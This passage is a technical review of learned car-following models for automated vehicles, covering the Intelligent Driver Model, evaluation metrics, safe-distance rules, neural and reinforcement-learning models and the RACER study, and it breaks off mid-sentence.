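# Learned car-following models for automated vehicles and the crashes they cause when driving rules are left out

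## What a car-following model does, how it is scored and which rules it may break

A car-following model is a function that computes a vehicle's acceleration from its own speed, its distance to the vehicle ahead and the difference between the two speeds. Researchers have worked on such models since General Motors ran following experiments in the 1950s. Planners use them to simulate traffic. A function of the same form can also control a real car's speed. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance to the vehicle ahead, computes an acceleration from much the same measurements.

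For decades people wrote these functions by hand, as formulas with a few adjustable constants. More recently, many groups have trained neural networks on recorded driving or let a program learn by trial and error in a simulator. The learned models often predict human acceleration more closely than the formulas do, but several have hit the car ahead or braked unsafely when they controlled a simulated vehicle. One explanation is that they lacked the safe-driving rules built into the formulas. A rival explanation is that they were trained poorly and on narrow data, and its proponents point out that hand-written rules fail too.

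### From acceleration to spacing

A car-following model sets the acceleration of one vehicle, the follower, as it drives behind another, the leader. The model receives the follower's speed $v$, the spacing $s$ from the follower's front bumper to the leader's rear bumper, and the relative speed $r$, which is the leader's speed minus the follower's. A negative $r$ means the gap is closing.

A simulation turns the resulting acceleration $a$ into motion in small time steps. Jin (2025), in *Provably safe and human-like car-following behaviors*, updates the speed first and then moves the car at the new speed:

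$$v(t+\Delta t)=v(t)+a(t)\,\Delta t,\qquad x(t+\Delta t)=x(t)+v(t+\Delta t)\,\Delta t$$

The spacing changes by the difference between the distances the two cars have covered, and the new speed, spacing and relative speed go back into the model. The order in which speed and position are updated matters. The common alternative, the explicit Euler method, moves the car at its old speed, and Jin cites a proof that this can produce a collision with a stopped leader even when the underlying model is collision-free. A simulated crash can therefore be partly due to the update method.

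### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, proposed the formula that has become the usual point of comparison for learned models, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM):

$$a=a_{\max}\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^{2}\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT-\frac{v\,r}{2\sqrt{a_{\max}\,b}}$$

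The bracket starts at 1, which means full acceleration $a_{\max}$, and two terms reduce it. The speed term $(v/v_0)^4$ is zero at standstill and reaches 1 at the desired speed $v_0$, so a car on an empty road stops accelerating there. The spacing term compares the actual spacing with a desired spacing $s^*$, which is the sum of a standstill gap $s_0$, the distance the car covers in a time gap $T$, and an extra allowance when the follower is catching up. The constant $b$ is a comfortable braking rate. Standard values are $a_{\max}$ = 0.73 m/s², $b$ = 1.67 m/s², $T$ = 1.6 s, $v_0$ = 120 km/h (33.3 m/s) and $s_0$ = 2 m.

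Suppose a follower is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 50 m behind a leader at the same speed. The desired spacing is 2 + 25 × 1.6 = 42 m. The speed term is 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32, the spacing term is (42/50)² ≈ 0.71, and the acceleration is −0.02 m/s², so the follower's speed is nearly constant. If the leader is travelling at 23 m/s instead, the relative speed is −2 m/s, which adds 22.6 m to the desired spacing and raises the spacing term to 1.67. The follower then brakes at 0.72 m/s². After a step of 0.1 s, its speed is 24.93 m/s and the spacing is 49.81 m, and the model repeats the calculation from these values.

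A car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed $v$ with a gap $s$ needs a constant deceleration of at least $v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. Treiber and colleagues show that, because the IDM squares its spacing term, it brakes at roughly the square of that figure divided by $b$. When 1 m/s² would be enough, the model brakes at 0.6 m/s², and the required deceleration rises a little. When 3 m/s² is needed, it brakes at 5.4 m/s², and the required deceleration falls. They call the model collision-free for this reason, although the formula sets no upper limit on braking.

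### One-step tests and rollouts

Researchers compare such a model with recorded driving in two ways. In a one-step test, the model predicts the next acceleration from a recorded state, then receives the next recorded state regardless of its prediction, so its errors do not accumulate. In a rollout, the follower starts at its recorded speed and spacing and the leader repeats its recorded speeds, but the model controls the follower, so each acceleration it predicts changes the states it receives next. Many papers call these open-loop and closed-loop evaluation, but usage varies. *NOVA* (2026), which fits formulas to human driving, uses "open-loop" for simulations of up to 30 seconds in which the fitted formula controls the follower.

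The two tests can favor different models. Treiber and Kesting (2014), in *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, fitted the IDM to one recorded drive through a German city, once step by step and once by simulating the whole drive. The step-by-step fit gave a maximum acceleration of 0.51 m/s² and a comfortable braking rate of 1.47 m/s², while the simulated fit nearly reversed them, at 1.46 and 0.63 m/s².

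The usual score in a one-step test is the acceleration error: the mean squared error (MSE) between predicted and recorded accelerations, or its square root (RMSE), which is in m/s². The weakness of this score lies partly in the recordings. NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a project of the US Federal Highway Administration, supplies the positions of all vehicles on several stretches of American freeway and city street, extracted from video. HighD, which researchers at RWTH Aachen University released in 2018, holds the tracks of about 110,000 vehicles that drones filmed above German motorways. Neither collection measures acceleration directly. Analysts have to work it out from positions, typically as a second difference:

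$$a_i=\frac{x_{i+1}-2x_i+x_{i-1}}{(\Delta t)^2}$$

At ten frames a second, the denominator is 0.01 s². If the video software misplaces a car by 10 cm in a single frame, the formula gives a false acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the deceleration of an emergency stop on a dry road. Smoothing removes much of this error, but the score then depends on how the data were smoothed. Treiber and Kesting also found negative speeds, negative spacings and cars that jump forwards, backwards or sideways in the NGSIM data. Using test cars with satellite receivers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *RACER*, Li, Halatsis and Stern (2023) divide the change in measured speed by 0.1 s, so an error of 5 cm/s in the speed becomes an error of 0.5 m/s² in the acceleration.

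Spacing error, the difference between simulated and recorded spacing over a rollout, avoids most of that noise. It is also more demanding, because a model fitted to spacing tends to get speed right as well, whereas one fitted to speed can still have large position errors. *Calibrating microscopic car following models for adaptive cruise control vehicles* (2020) reports this difference from earlier work. Spacing error can be measured in metres or as a percentage of the real spacing. *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data* (2008) gives the example of a simulated gap of 10 m where the real one was 5 m, an error of 100%; the same 5 m at a spacing of 100 m is an error of 5%. Short gaps matter most for safety, and an average in metres can hide large percentage errors at those gaps.

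### How a small error grows

If a model's acceleration is always 0.1 m/s² too high, its RMSE in a one-step test is 0.1 m/s², which is small beside the 0.72 m/s² of gentle braking in the example above. When the model drives the follower over many steps, the error accumulates. The speed error is 0.1 × *t*, or 1 m/s after 10 s. The spacing error is ½ × 0.1 × *t*², or 5 m after 10 s and 45 m after 30 s. A follower that began 50 m behind its leader would be 5 m behind after 30 s.

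In *Bi-scale Car-following Model Calibration for Corridor Based on Trajectory*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2023) derive the general result that the speed error at any moment is the sum of all past acceleration errors, and the position error is a weighted sum of them in which the oldest weigh most. Random errors partly cancel in these sums, but a steady bias accumulates. Even a one-step acceleration error leaves the speed permanently off and the position error growing.

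The figure of 45 m does assume that the follower ignores its shrinking gap, and a working model would not. Li and colleagues fitted a simple linear formula to a car with adaptive cruise control at its shortest-gap setting:

$$a=0.052\,(s-13.8-0.796\,v)+0.236\,r$$

With the same bias of 0.1 m/s² added to this formula, a car behind a leader at constant speed settles about 1.9 m closer than it would without the bias (0.1 ÷ 0.052), because at that shorter gap the formula gives 0.1 m/s² less acceleration, which cancels the bias. The harm from a small error therefore depends on how the model responds to the states the error leads to. A network that has learned to respond weakly to a short gap, or in the wrong direction, lacks this correction. An average over recorded states may not reveal the problem, because human drivers seldom let the dangerous states arise.

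The two tests also give different results in studies of related problems. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) compared two versions of a network that predicts the paths of road users, one of which had trained on the consequences of its own predictions. Their collision rates were equal at the start of a rollout and diverged as it went on. *A Probabilistic Lateral Motion Prediction Model with Improved Response Fidelity* (2026) compared models of a car's sideways motion. One model had less than half the one-step error of another (0.005 against 0.012 m/s in sideways speed), but when it ran freely through a whole recording, it finished 22 to 36 m out of position, depending on how the researchers had selected the trained version.

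### Collision rate and time to collision

The collision rate is the share of rollouts in which the spacing falls to zero. It is the most direct safety score, but a rate of zero may reflect a safe model, a cautious setting or a leader that never braked hard. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a simulated leader braked in front of an IDM follower, and no collisions occurred with the default settings because they keep very large gaps. The study then varied the followers from timid to aggressive and recorded the smallest gap in each run as well as the collisions.

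Time to collision (TTC), used to detect near misses, is the spacing divided by the closing speed. It gives the time until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. The follower above, 50 m behind a leader and 2 m/s faster, has a TTC of 25 s. TTC does not capture the risk of following too closely at equal speeds. Two cars 10 m apart, both at 30 m/s, are not closing and so have no finite TTC. But if the leader brakes hard and the follower takes one second to respond with equal braking, the follower needs a 30 m gap to avoid a collision, three times the actual gap.

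### Rules about the direction of a response

Rational driving constraints say which way the acceleration may move when one input changes and the other two stay fixed:

$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial v}\le 0,\qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial s}\ge 0,\qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial r}\ge 0$$

A follower's acceleration must not rise as its own speed increases, and must not fall as the gap grows or as the leader pulls away faster. The IDM satisfies these rules in the settled situation above. An extra 1 m/s of the follower's own speed lowers its acceleration by 0.08 m/s², an extra metre of gap raises it by 0.02 m/s², and an extra 1 m/s of relative speed raises it by 0.28 m/s².

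The usual reference for these conditions is a survey by Wilson and Ward (2010), *Car-following models*, which later papers date 2011. *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions* (2025), for example, credits Wilson and Ward. Wilson (2008) had already stated the conditions in *Mechanisms for spatio-temporal pattern formation in highway traffic models* as necessary for "rational driver behaviour". The original purpose was to study traffic jams. Ward and Wilson (2011), in *Criteria for convective versus absolute string instability in car-following models*, impose the conditions only around steady following, where all cars keep the same speed and spacing. There, the strict form of the conditions guarantees that every car in a line returns to steady driving after a small disturbance, provided the car at the front holds its speed. It does not guarantee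 string stability, which means that a disturbance shrinks as it passes back along the line, so each car may recover even though the one behind it swings wider.

The three constraints do not rule out a crash either, because a response can have the right direction and still be far too weak. Li and colleagues, who describe the constraints as critical for safety, also fitted their linear formula to the longest-gap setting of the cruise control and obtained $a=0.018\,(s-2.489\,v)+0.105\,r$. This formula satisfies all three constraints in every possible state. If a car following it approaches a stationary car at 30 m/s from 100 m away, it needs to brake at a constant 4.5 m/s² to stop in time. Under the formula, it starts braking at 2.7 m/s² and hits the stationary car about four seconds later at roughly 18 m/s. The data used for the fit contained nothing like this emergency, so the example does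 not show how the real car would behave.

### Rules about distance

A safe-distance rule concerns how strongly the follower responds to the leader. It requires the follower to keep enough space to stop without a collision if the leader brakes hard. Peter Gipps built such a rule into a car-following model in 1981. At each time step, the follower takes either the speed it would choose on an open road or the highest speed from which it could still stop behind the leader, allowing for its reaction time and a safety margin, whichever is lower.

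The best-known recent version is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which three researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out: Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They assume that the leader brakes at up to $b_{\text{lead}}$. The follower meanwhile takes a response time $\rho$ to react, may accelerate at up to $a_{\text{resp}}$ during it, and then brakes at no less than $b_{\text{own}}$. The smallest safe distance is

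$$d_{\min}=v\rho+\tfrac12 a_{\text{resp}}\rho^2+\frac{(v+a_{\text{resp}}\rho)^2}{2b_{\text{own}}}-\frac{v_{\text{lead}}^2}{2b_{\text{lead}}}$$

or zero if the result is negative. The opening pair of terms is the distance the follower covers before it brakes, the fraction after them is its braking distance, and the formula subtracts the leader's braking distance. With both cars at 30 m/s, a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 2 m/s² during the response, own braking of 4 m/s² and leader braking of 8 m/s², the sum is 30 + 1 + 128 − 56.25, or about 103 m. That is more than the 85 m at which the IDM settles at the same speed with its standard values.

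Much of the 103 m comes from the assumption that the follower brakes half as hard as the leader. If the follower is also assumed to brake at 8 m/s², the distance falls to 39 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that pessimistic values cover more emergencies but make the car so defensive that it obstructs traffic, and they argue that regulators should set the values.

When the distance is too short, the rule lets the follower accelerate no harder than $a_{\text{resp}}$ during the response time. After that, the follower must brake at $b_{\text{own}}$ or more until the distance is safe again, and a car at a standstill must not set off. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a follower that always does this never hits its leader from behind, as long as the leader does not reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) studies the same rule using formal verification,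 in which a mathematical proof covers every case that a model of the two cars allows.

### Overrides, penalties and the law

A learned model does not automatically follow a stated rule. One way to discourage violations is to add a penalty term to the training objective, which increases the training loss when the model breaks the rule but does not make breaking it impossible. Li and colleagues apply the rational driving constraints this way, adding a penalty wherever one of the three derivatives has the wrong sign.

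The other method leaves the learned model unchanged and adds an override, a separate check that replaces the model's action when it would break a rule. Some papers call this a shield or a safety check. Suppose a model at 30 m/s, 80 m behind a leader at the same speed, proposes to accelerate at 0.3 m/s². An override that enforces the 103 m rule allows this for the one-second response time, then brakes at 4 m/s² for a little under a second, until the lower speed makes the gap sufficient. Because the check, not the model, prevents any crash avoided this way, it is important to know how the model performs without it. *NOVA* reports a high crash rate in simulation and attributes it to the training target, a smoothed acceleration 0.8 s in the future, which describes what drivers will do rather than the braking a controller needs at the moment it acts. The paper uses an override to mask this mismatch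 in timing.

These are all rules of safe following, but they are only partly traffic law. Highway codes don't set conditions on partial derivatives. They commonly require drivers to keep a safe distance, but tend to leave the number to judgement or a rule of thumb such as two seconds. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety comes closest to the law, as an interpretation of the duty of care in tort, the general obligation to take reasonable care when one's actions could harm others. Its full version also covers cutting in, right of way and places with poor visibility, which a car-following model cannot represent with its three inputs.

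## How learned models are trained and what accuracy they report

The IDM has five adjustable constants, while a neural network has hundreds or many thousands of adjustable numbers, called weights, and no formula fixed in advance. The network's inputs pass through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by its weights, adds the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The last layer gives the output. Training usually starts from random weights and changes them in small steps, each in the direction that reduces a chosen error.

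The most direct choice is to compare the network's acceleration with a recorded driver's. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, describe this method under its usual name, behavior cloning. For a car-following network $f_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ and $N$ recorded moments, the error is

$$L(\theta)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(f_\theta(v_i,s_i,r_i)-a_i\bigr)^2$$

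The mean squared error (MSE) of a one-step test weights every recorded moment equally, so a few seconds of hard braking among hours of steady following barely affect the result.

### Feedforward networks

Zhu, Wang and Wang (2019), in *Human-Like Autonomous Car-Following Model with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trace neural car-following models to 2003, when Jia and colleagues trained a small feedforward network to compute acceleration from the gap, the relative speed, the follower's speed and its driver's desired speed. A feedforward network has no memory, so its output depends only on the current inputs.

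*Neural Agent Car-Following Models* (Panwai and Dia, 2007) reports that neural networks outperformed two families of hand-written models, Gipps's and the psychophysical models. In psychophysical models, drivers react only when a change in distance or speed crosses a threshold. For their 2005 conference paper, Panwai and Dia trained networks on five minutes of stop-and-go driving in Stuttgart (3,000 samples) to compute the follower's speed from the leader's speed and the distance between the cars. They chose among networks by classification rate, the share of samples that a network assigned to the correct one of five driving modes, such as "approaching" or "danger" (a gap under 10 m). Then they let each network drive the follower in a traffic simulator for five minutes.

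| Model | Samples classified correctly | R² of predicted speed | RMS error of distance in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation network | 96.6% | 0.95 | 4.14 |
| Fuzzy ARTMAP network | 96.5% | 0.97 | 4.86 |
| Radial basis network, first version | 96.4% | 0.81 | 40.16 |
| Radial basis network, second version | 96.3% | 0.80 | 40.76 |
| Gipps model | – | – | 4.99 |

The classification rates are almost identical, but the radial basis networks had about ten times the error of the back-propagation network when driving in simulation. The fuzzy network slightly outperformed the Gipps model on distance, but its speed oscillated in a way that Panwai and Dia call unrealistic. The back-propagation network also outperformed the Gipps model, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the simulation covered the same five minutes of recorded driving that had supplied the network's training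 samples.

*A rule-based neural network approach to model driver naturalistic behavior in traffic* (Higgs, Chong and colleagues, 2013) covers safety-critical events as well as normal following. Its network is made up of fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules whose conditions can be partly true, and it learns these rules separately for each driver. An earlier Virginia Tech thesis, *Modeling Naturalistic Driver Behavior in Traffic Using Machine Learning*, used a back-propagation network for following and a separate fuzzy learner for the critical events.

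### Networks with a memory

A feedforward network gives the same answer to the same speed, spacing and relative speed, whatever happened a moment before. Human drivers don't. A recurrent network carries a set of internal values $h$ from one step to the next:

$$h_t=\max(0,\;W_h h_{t-1}+W_i I_t+b_i),\qquad a_t=W_o h_t+b_o$$

Here $I_t$ holds the current inputs, and the matrices $W$ and constants $b$ are the weights. The term $W_h h_{t-1}$ brings in the past.

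*A recurrent neural network based microscopic car following model* (2017), by Zhou, Qu and Li, found that earlier networks were generally accurate in normal traffic but not in traffic oscillation, the waves of braking and accelerating that run back through a queue. Their own network, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, receives the gap, relative speed and speed, and outputs the acceleration for the next step. Its training error is the squared relative error in spacing:

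$$\left(\frac{s_{\text{sim}}-s_{\text{rec}}}{s_{\text{rec}}}\right)^2$$

where $s_{\text{sim}}$ is the simulated and $s_{\text{rec}}$ the recorded spacing. Unlike behavior cloning, this objective covers the consequences of the network's own accelerations. Like any percentage error, it also gives short gaps more weight.

In 2018, two other groups published networks that use learned gates to better control what they keep in memory and what they discard. Huang and colleagues used long short-term memory (LSTM). According to *Platoon trajectories generation* (2019), the LSTM reproduced asymmetric driving, the tendency to respond differently when speeding up and when slowing down, better than the IDM did. Wang and colleagues used gated recurrent units, a simplified LSTM, and reported "significantly higher simulation accuracy than existing car-following models" in *Capturing Car-Following Behaviors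 by Deep Learning*. Mo, Shi and Di (2020) write in *A Physics-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Car-Following Models* that recurrent models usually take a series of recent spacings, speeds and relative speeds and produce an acceleration or a speed.

*A Driving Regime-Embedded Deep Learning Framework for Modeling Intra-Driver Heterogeneity* (2025) simulated lines of vehicles in mild and severe stop-and-go traffic. Every model it tested had larger errors in the severe case, where the mean squared position error was on average 126.7% higher than in the mild case.

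### Transformers and language models

A transformer processes a whole stretch of driving at once and computes how relevant each moment is to every other, instead of carrying a memory from one step to the next. *TransFollower* (2022) applied this design to car-following. Its inputs are past spacings and speeds, according to the benchmark study *FollowNet* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2023).

*EditFollower* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2024) trains both an LSTM and a transformer to predict the follower's next speed from five inputs: the spacing, both cars' speeds, the relative speed and a "discourtesy level" that sets the driving style. The training error adds up errors in speed, spacing and style. The paper reports lower spacing and speed errors than its baselines on HighD and on recordings from Waymo, the self-driving car company. The discourtesy level is a statistic of a driver's own motion,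 such as the standard deviation of speed divided by its mean. This complicates the comparison with the baselines, because a test that computes the level from the drive being predicted gives the network part of the answer. In one variant, the LSTM instead outputs values for the IDM's constants, and the IDM formula then determines how the follower moves.

*GenFollower* (2024) treats car-following as a language task and prompts GPT-3.5, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, to predict the follower's path. Without training on driving data, it had a mean squared spacing error of 25.69 on Waymo recordings, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5.1 m. Fine-tuning on driving data reduced this to 22.44, or about 4.7 m. *A Knowledge-Informed Deep Learning Paradigm for Generalizable and Stability-Optimized Car-Following Models* (2025) lists heavy computation and hallucination among the obstacles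 to letting a language model control a vehicle directly.

More recent work uses AI to write a formula instead. In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following laws from multi-source trajectory data* (2026), Xu, Sun and colleagues combined an automated search with an AI agent that examined where candidate formulas went wrong and proposed changes. The resulting formula had a lower RMSE of spacing than the best of seven hand-written models on each dataset, by 9.11% on Shanghai recordings, 7.59% on NGSIM and 21.73% on Waymo. Those gains were obtained with constants fitted separately to every drive. Xu and colleagues say only that the formula remains competitive when one set of constants is used for each dataset.

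### Learning by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent drives in a simulator, receives a numerical reward after each step and changes its behavior to collect more reward. It does not need to be given the correct acceleration for each moment. Zhu and colleagues say they were the first to apply deep reinforcement learning to car-following. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that suits problems where the action is a continuous quantity such as acceleration.

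The state $z$ consists of the follower's speed, the spacing and the relative speed. The action is an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s². Training takes place in rollouts with steps of 0.1 s. DDPG trains two networks. The actor, $\mu$, turns a state into an acceleration. The critic, $Q$, estimates the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state. In the basic version each has a single hidden layer of 30 units, so the actor has just 151 weights. One training step runs as follows:

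1. The actor proposes an acceleration, and the program adds random noise so that the agent also tries alternatives.
2. The simulator applies the result for 0.1 s and returns a reward $R$ and a new state $z'$. The program stores the state, action, reward and new state in a memory of 10,000 entries.
3. The program draws 256 entries at random from this memory, because successive moments of one drive are too alike to train on in order.
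4. For each entry it computes a target, $y=R+0.9\,Q'\bigl(z',\mu'(z')\bigr)$, and adjusts the critic to bring its estimate closer to $y$. $Q'$ and $\mu'$ are copies of the two networks that move only 1% of the way towards the originals at each step, which keeps the target steady.
5. It adjusts the actor's weights in the direction that raises the critic's estimate.

The factor 0.9 in the target discounts future rewards, and at ten steps a second their value shrinks quickly. A reward one second away counts for 35% of its value (0.9¹⁰), and one four seconds away for 1.5%. A driver at motorway speed may have to brake four seconds or more before a crash would happen. Even if the reward included a penalty for crashing, the penalty would count for very little while braking could still prevent the crash.

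It does not include one. The reward measures only how closely the simulated drive matches the recorded one, in spacing or in speed. For speed, the paper prints it as

$$R_t=\log\left|\frac{v_{\text{sim}}(t)-v_{\text{rec}}(t)}{v_{\text{rec}}(t)}\right|$$

As printed, the formula gives a higher reward for a larger error. It is presumably missing a minus sign, since training did reduce the error.

The recordings come from the Shanghai Naturalistic Driving Study, in which 60 people drove instrumented cars. Zhu and colleagues selected 20 drivers and 100 following periods for each, 827 minutes in all. They trained a separate model for each driver on 70 of that driver's periods. The best version used the speed reward and took the last second of driving as input, to represent reaction time. On each driver's remaining 30 periods, its error was 18% in spacing and 5% in speed. These errors were lower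 than those of the IDM, the recurrent network of Zhou and colleagues, and an ordinary network trained on recorded accelerations.

The comparison with the ordinary network is the most informative because that network had the same structure as the basic actor. Adding one second of history to its input made the ordinary network perform worse. These results suggest that the agent's advantage came from training in rollouts, where it had to deal with the results of its own errors, and not from a larger network or more input.

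The 18% figure somewhat overstates the model's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues ran 60 rounds of training per driver and kept the agent with the smallest sum of training and test errors, so they used the test periods both to choose the model and to evaluate it. When they applied a model trained on one driver to another, the spacing error rose to between 20% and 27% on average, depending on the drivers' styles. It was highest for models of cautious drivers applied to aggressive ones. The percentage is the sum of all squared spacing errors divided by the sum of all squared spacings, rather than an average of percentage errors, so a 2 m error adds no more to it at a gap of 4 m than at 60 m.

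The actor's action range limits braking to 3 m/s², and further training cannot change that. At 27 m/s, the highest recorded speed, the car would need 122 m to stop. The study recorded following only at distances under 120 m, so at that speed the actor could not stop in time for a stationary car that came into view within that range. *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Wang and Wang, 2019), a separate paper by the same researchers, argues that imitating human drivers may not be the best goal for an automated car, and puts other aims into the reward.

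### Adding a hand-written model to the training objective

A physics-informed network tries to combine the flexibility of a network with the structure of a formula. Mo and colleagues train it on two sets of states. The first contains $N_O$ recorded states with their recorded accelerations $\hat a_i$. The second contains $N_C$ states for which no recording is necessary, because a hand-written model such as the IDM supplies the acceleration. Writing $z$ for a state again, the loss is

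$$L=\alpha\,\frac1{N_O}\sum_{i=1}^{N_O}\bigl(f_\theta(z_i)-\hat a_i\bigr)^2+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1{N_C}\sum_{j=1}^{N_C}\bigl(f_\theta(z_j)-f_{\text{IDM}}(z_j)\bigr)^2$$

The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. When $\alpha = 1$, the second sum disappears and the network is an ordinary neural network, and when $\alpha = 0$, it learns only to copy the IDM.

When $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, the loss favours an acceleration between the recorded one and the IDM's. Suppose both sums contain the same state, where the recorded driver braked at 1 m/s² and the IDM would brake at 3 m/s². The output that minimises the loss for that state is $\alpha\hat a+(1-\alpha)a_{\text{IDM}}$, which for $\alpha$ = 0.7 is −1.6 m/s², about half the braking that the IDM would apply. Averaging weakens the constraint further. With 50 states in the second sum, a departure of 3 m/s² from the IDM at one dangerous state adds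 only 0.3 × 9/50 = 0.054 to the loss. Lowering the MSE on the recorded data by 0.08 would more than offset this. The second sum is thus a mild penalty on differences in acceleration, and it does not test whether the spacing is safe.

Mo and colleagues first generated data with the IDM itself and added noise. The physics-informed network's MSE was on average 16.80% lower than the plain network's in "emergency braking" (a steady 2 m/s² in this experiment) and 1.26% lower in cruising. They then used 50 similar following episodes from the NGSIM recordings of US Highway 101. The calibrated IDM had a larger one-step error than the plain network, and the physics-informed network had a smaller error than both, mainly when training data were scarce. Even the largest training set had only 100 recorded states, and the smallest had 5, for a network with about 330,000 weights. The physics-informed networks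 also had the lowest position and speed errors in rollouts, by a wider margin than in one-step error.

Two details of the method matter for safety. First, in the simulated experiments, the value of $\alpha$ with the lowest test error was small when data were few and rose towards 1 as data increased. Tuning this weight for accuracy therefore tends to remove the hand-written model once there are enough recordings. Second, one variant adjusts the IDM's constants during training, along with the network's weights. With the largest NGSIM training set, the IDM's time gap settled at 0.50 s and its standstill gap at 1.7 m, compared with standard values of 1.6 s and 2 m. At 10 m/s behind a leader at the same speed, the desired spacing is then under 7 m instead of 18 m. A network trained to stay close to this version of the IDM therefore learns to tailgate, although Mo and colleagues describe the fitted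 constants as realistic, and they may well reflect how people drive in a Los Angeles rush hour.

### What smoothing does to the scores

*NOVA* points out a side effect of smoothing the noisy NGSIM accelerations. In its smoothed data, consecutive accelerations, a tenth of a second apart, had a correlation of 0.934, which "can inflate reported accuracy for sequence models".

A rule that repeats the last acceleration can predict the next one accurately without any information about the leader. If successive accelerations have correlation $\rho$ and the same variance $\sigma^2$, the rule's mean squared error is $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$, or 0.13 $\sigma^2$ for $\rho$ = 0.934. The rule therefore accounts for 87% of the variance in acceleration, while the best formula in *NOVA* accounts for 33% when it has to predict 0.8 s ahead. A recurrent network that receives recent speeds can work out the last acceleration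 and repeat it, and would then score very well in a one-step test without having learned to follow a car.

Much of the correlation may come from smoothing rather than from the drivers. One of *NOVA*'s smoothing methods replaces each value with the average of 15 frames. Neighbouring averages share 14 of their 15 frames, so even unrelated numbers would show a correlation of 14/15, or 0.933, between neighbouring values after this smoothing.

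Splitting the data at random adds to the effect. Panwai and Dia trained on 70% of the samples in their five-minute recording. If they chose these at random, as their description implies, about 91% of the validation samples had at least one immediate neighbour, 0.1 s away, in the training set. *NOVA* avoids this by putting all of each vehicle's data in the same set. It has a related weakness, however, because its 15-frame average is centred. The inputs at any moment therefore include data from the next 0.7 s, which a controller in a moving car would not have. The averaged frames also overlap with those used to calculate the acceleration that the formula has to predict.

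The same study casts doubt on the IDM as a baseline for one-step tests. Fitted to NGSIM accelerations, the IDM had an R² of −68%, meaning it did worse than always predicting the average. Three of its five constants ended up at the edge of the permitted range. The fit was poor partly because the test required predicting the acceleration 0.8 s later, which the formula was not designed to do. A network can also beat the IDM on such a test and still drive poorly. Most of this criticism does not apply to rollout scores, including the 18% from Zhu and colleagues, because the model receives recorded states only at the start.

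### Which studies counted collisions

Panwai and Dia put their networks in control of a simulated car. They reported errors in distance and plotted speed and traffic flow, but did not report collisions. Mo and colleagues define their test scores as errors in acceleration, position and speed. Zhu and colleagues report errors in spacing and speed. They state that their approach does not address "absolute safety issues", which they leave to a separate collision-avoidance system that would act as an override.

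Some researchers did account for the risk of collisions. According to Mo and colleagues, Yang and colleagues' 2018 model combined the outputs of a neural network and the Gipps model, with the mixture chosen to avoid collisions. *FollowNet* made the collision rate one of its standard scores. *GenFollower* reported a collision rate of 8%, or 6% after fine-tuning, and described its model's safety as competitive.

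Spacing error cannot replace this count of collisions, because it doesn't show whether the simulated gap was too large or too small. If the real gap was 2 m, simulated gaps of 5 m and −1 m both have an error of 3 m, but the first is cautious and the second means the follower overlaps the leader by 1 m. The simulation also might not stop at a collision. Zhu and colleagues describe runs ending only at the last recorded time step, so a follower that drove through its leader could continue, and its error might even shrink again.

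## A network that predicted acceleration well and crashed when it drove

Li and colleagues trained four car-following models on the same recordings and then let each drive a simulated car. One, a plain neural network, predicted the recorded accelerations well but hit the car ahead when it drove. Another network, trained with a penalty for breaking the rational driving constraints, drove the same stretch with a typical spacing error of 39 cm. They named this network RACER, short for "Rational Artificial Intelligence Car-following model Enhanced by Reality", and they regard the constraints as essential for any learned model that controls a car. The study dates from 2023, and a revised version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Transportation Systems* in November 2025.

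### The recordings and the four models

Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019) made the recordings for *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?* by driving seven 2018-model-year cars behind a lead car, with adaptive cruise control on, for more than 1,200 miles. The RACER study uses data from only one of the seven, a full-size sedan labelled Vehicle A, and only from the oscillatory run. The leader alternated between 24.5 and 21.9 m/s, then between 24.5 and 20.1 m/s, and held each speed for at least 30 seconds. The sedan's cruise control does not work below 25 mph (11.2 m/s), so the data cannot contain a stationary leader.

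The run gave about ten minutes of driving data. Li and colleagues used 80% of it for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They did this for both the shortest and longest gap settings of the cruise control. They chose cruise control over human drivers because they assume that an automated system should obey the constraints, whereas people sometimes briefly break them.

The first model is the linear formula from which the earlier examples took their numbers. Its name is OVRV, for optimal velocity with relative velocity:

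$$a=k_1(s-\eta-\tau v)+k_2\,r$$

The follower's target gap at speed $v$ is $\eta+\tau v$, where $\eta$ is the gap at standstill and $\tau$ is a time gap. Its acceleration is $k_1$ times the gap in excess of this target, plus $k_2$ times the leader's speed relative to the follower. At the shortest-gap setting, the fitted values are $k_1$ = 0.052, $k_2$ = 0.236, $\tau$ = 0.796 s and $\eta$ = 13.836 m.

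The second model is an LSTM with five layers of 64 units, which receives recent accelerations, spacings and the speeds of both cars. The third is a physics-informed network with the same LSTM, trained with a loss that pulls it towards OVRV instead of the IDM. The fourth, RACER, also contains this LSTM and has a second input with only the current speed, spacing and relative speed.

### How RACER penalises a wrong response

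RACER's training loss adds three terms to the mean squared error:

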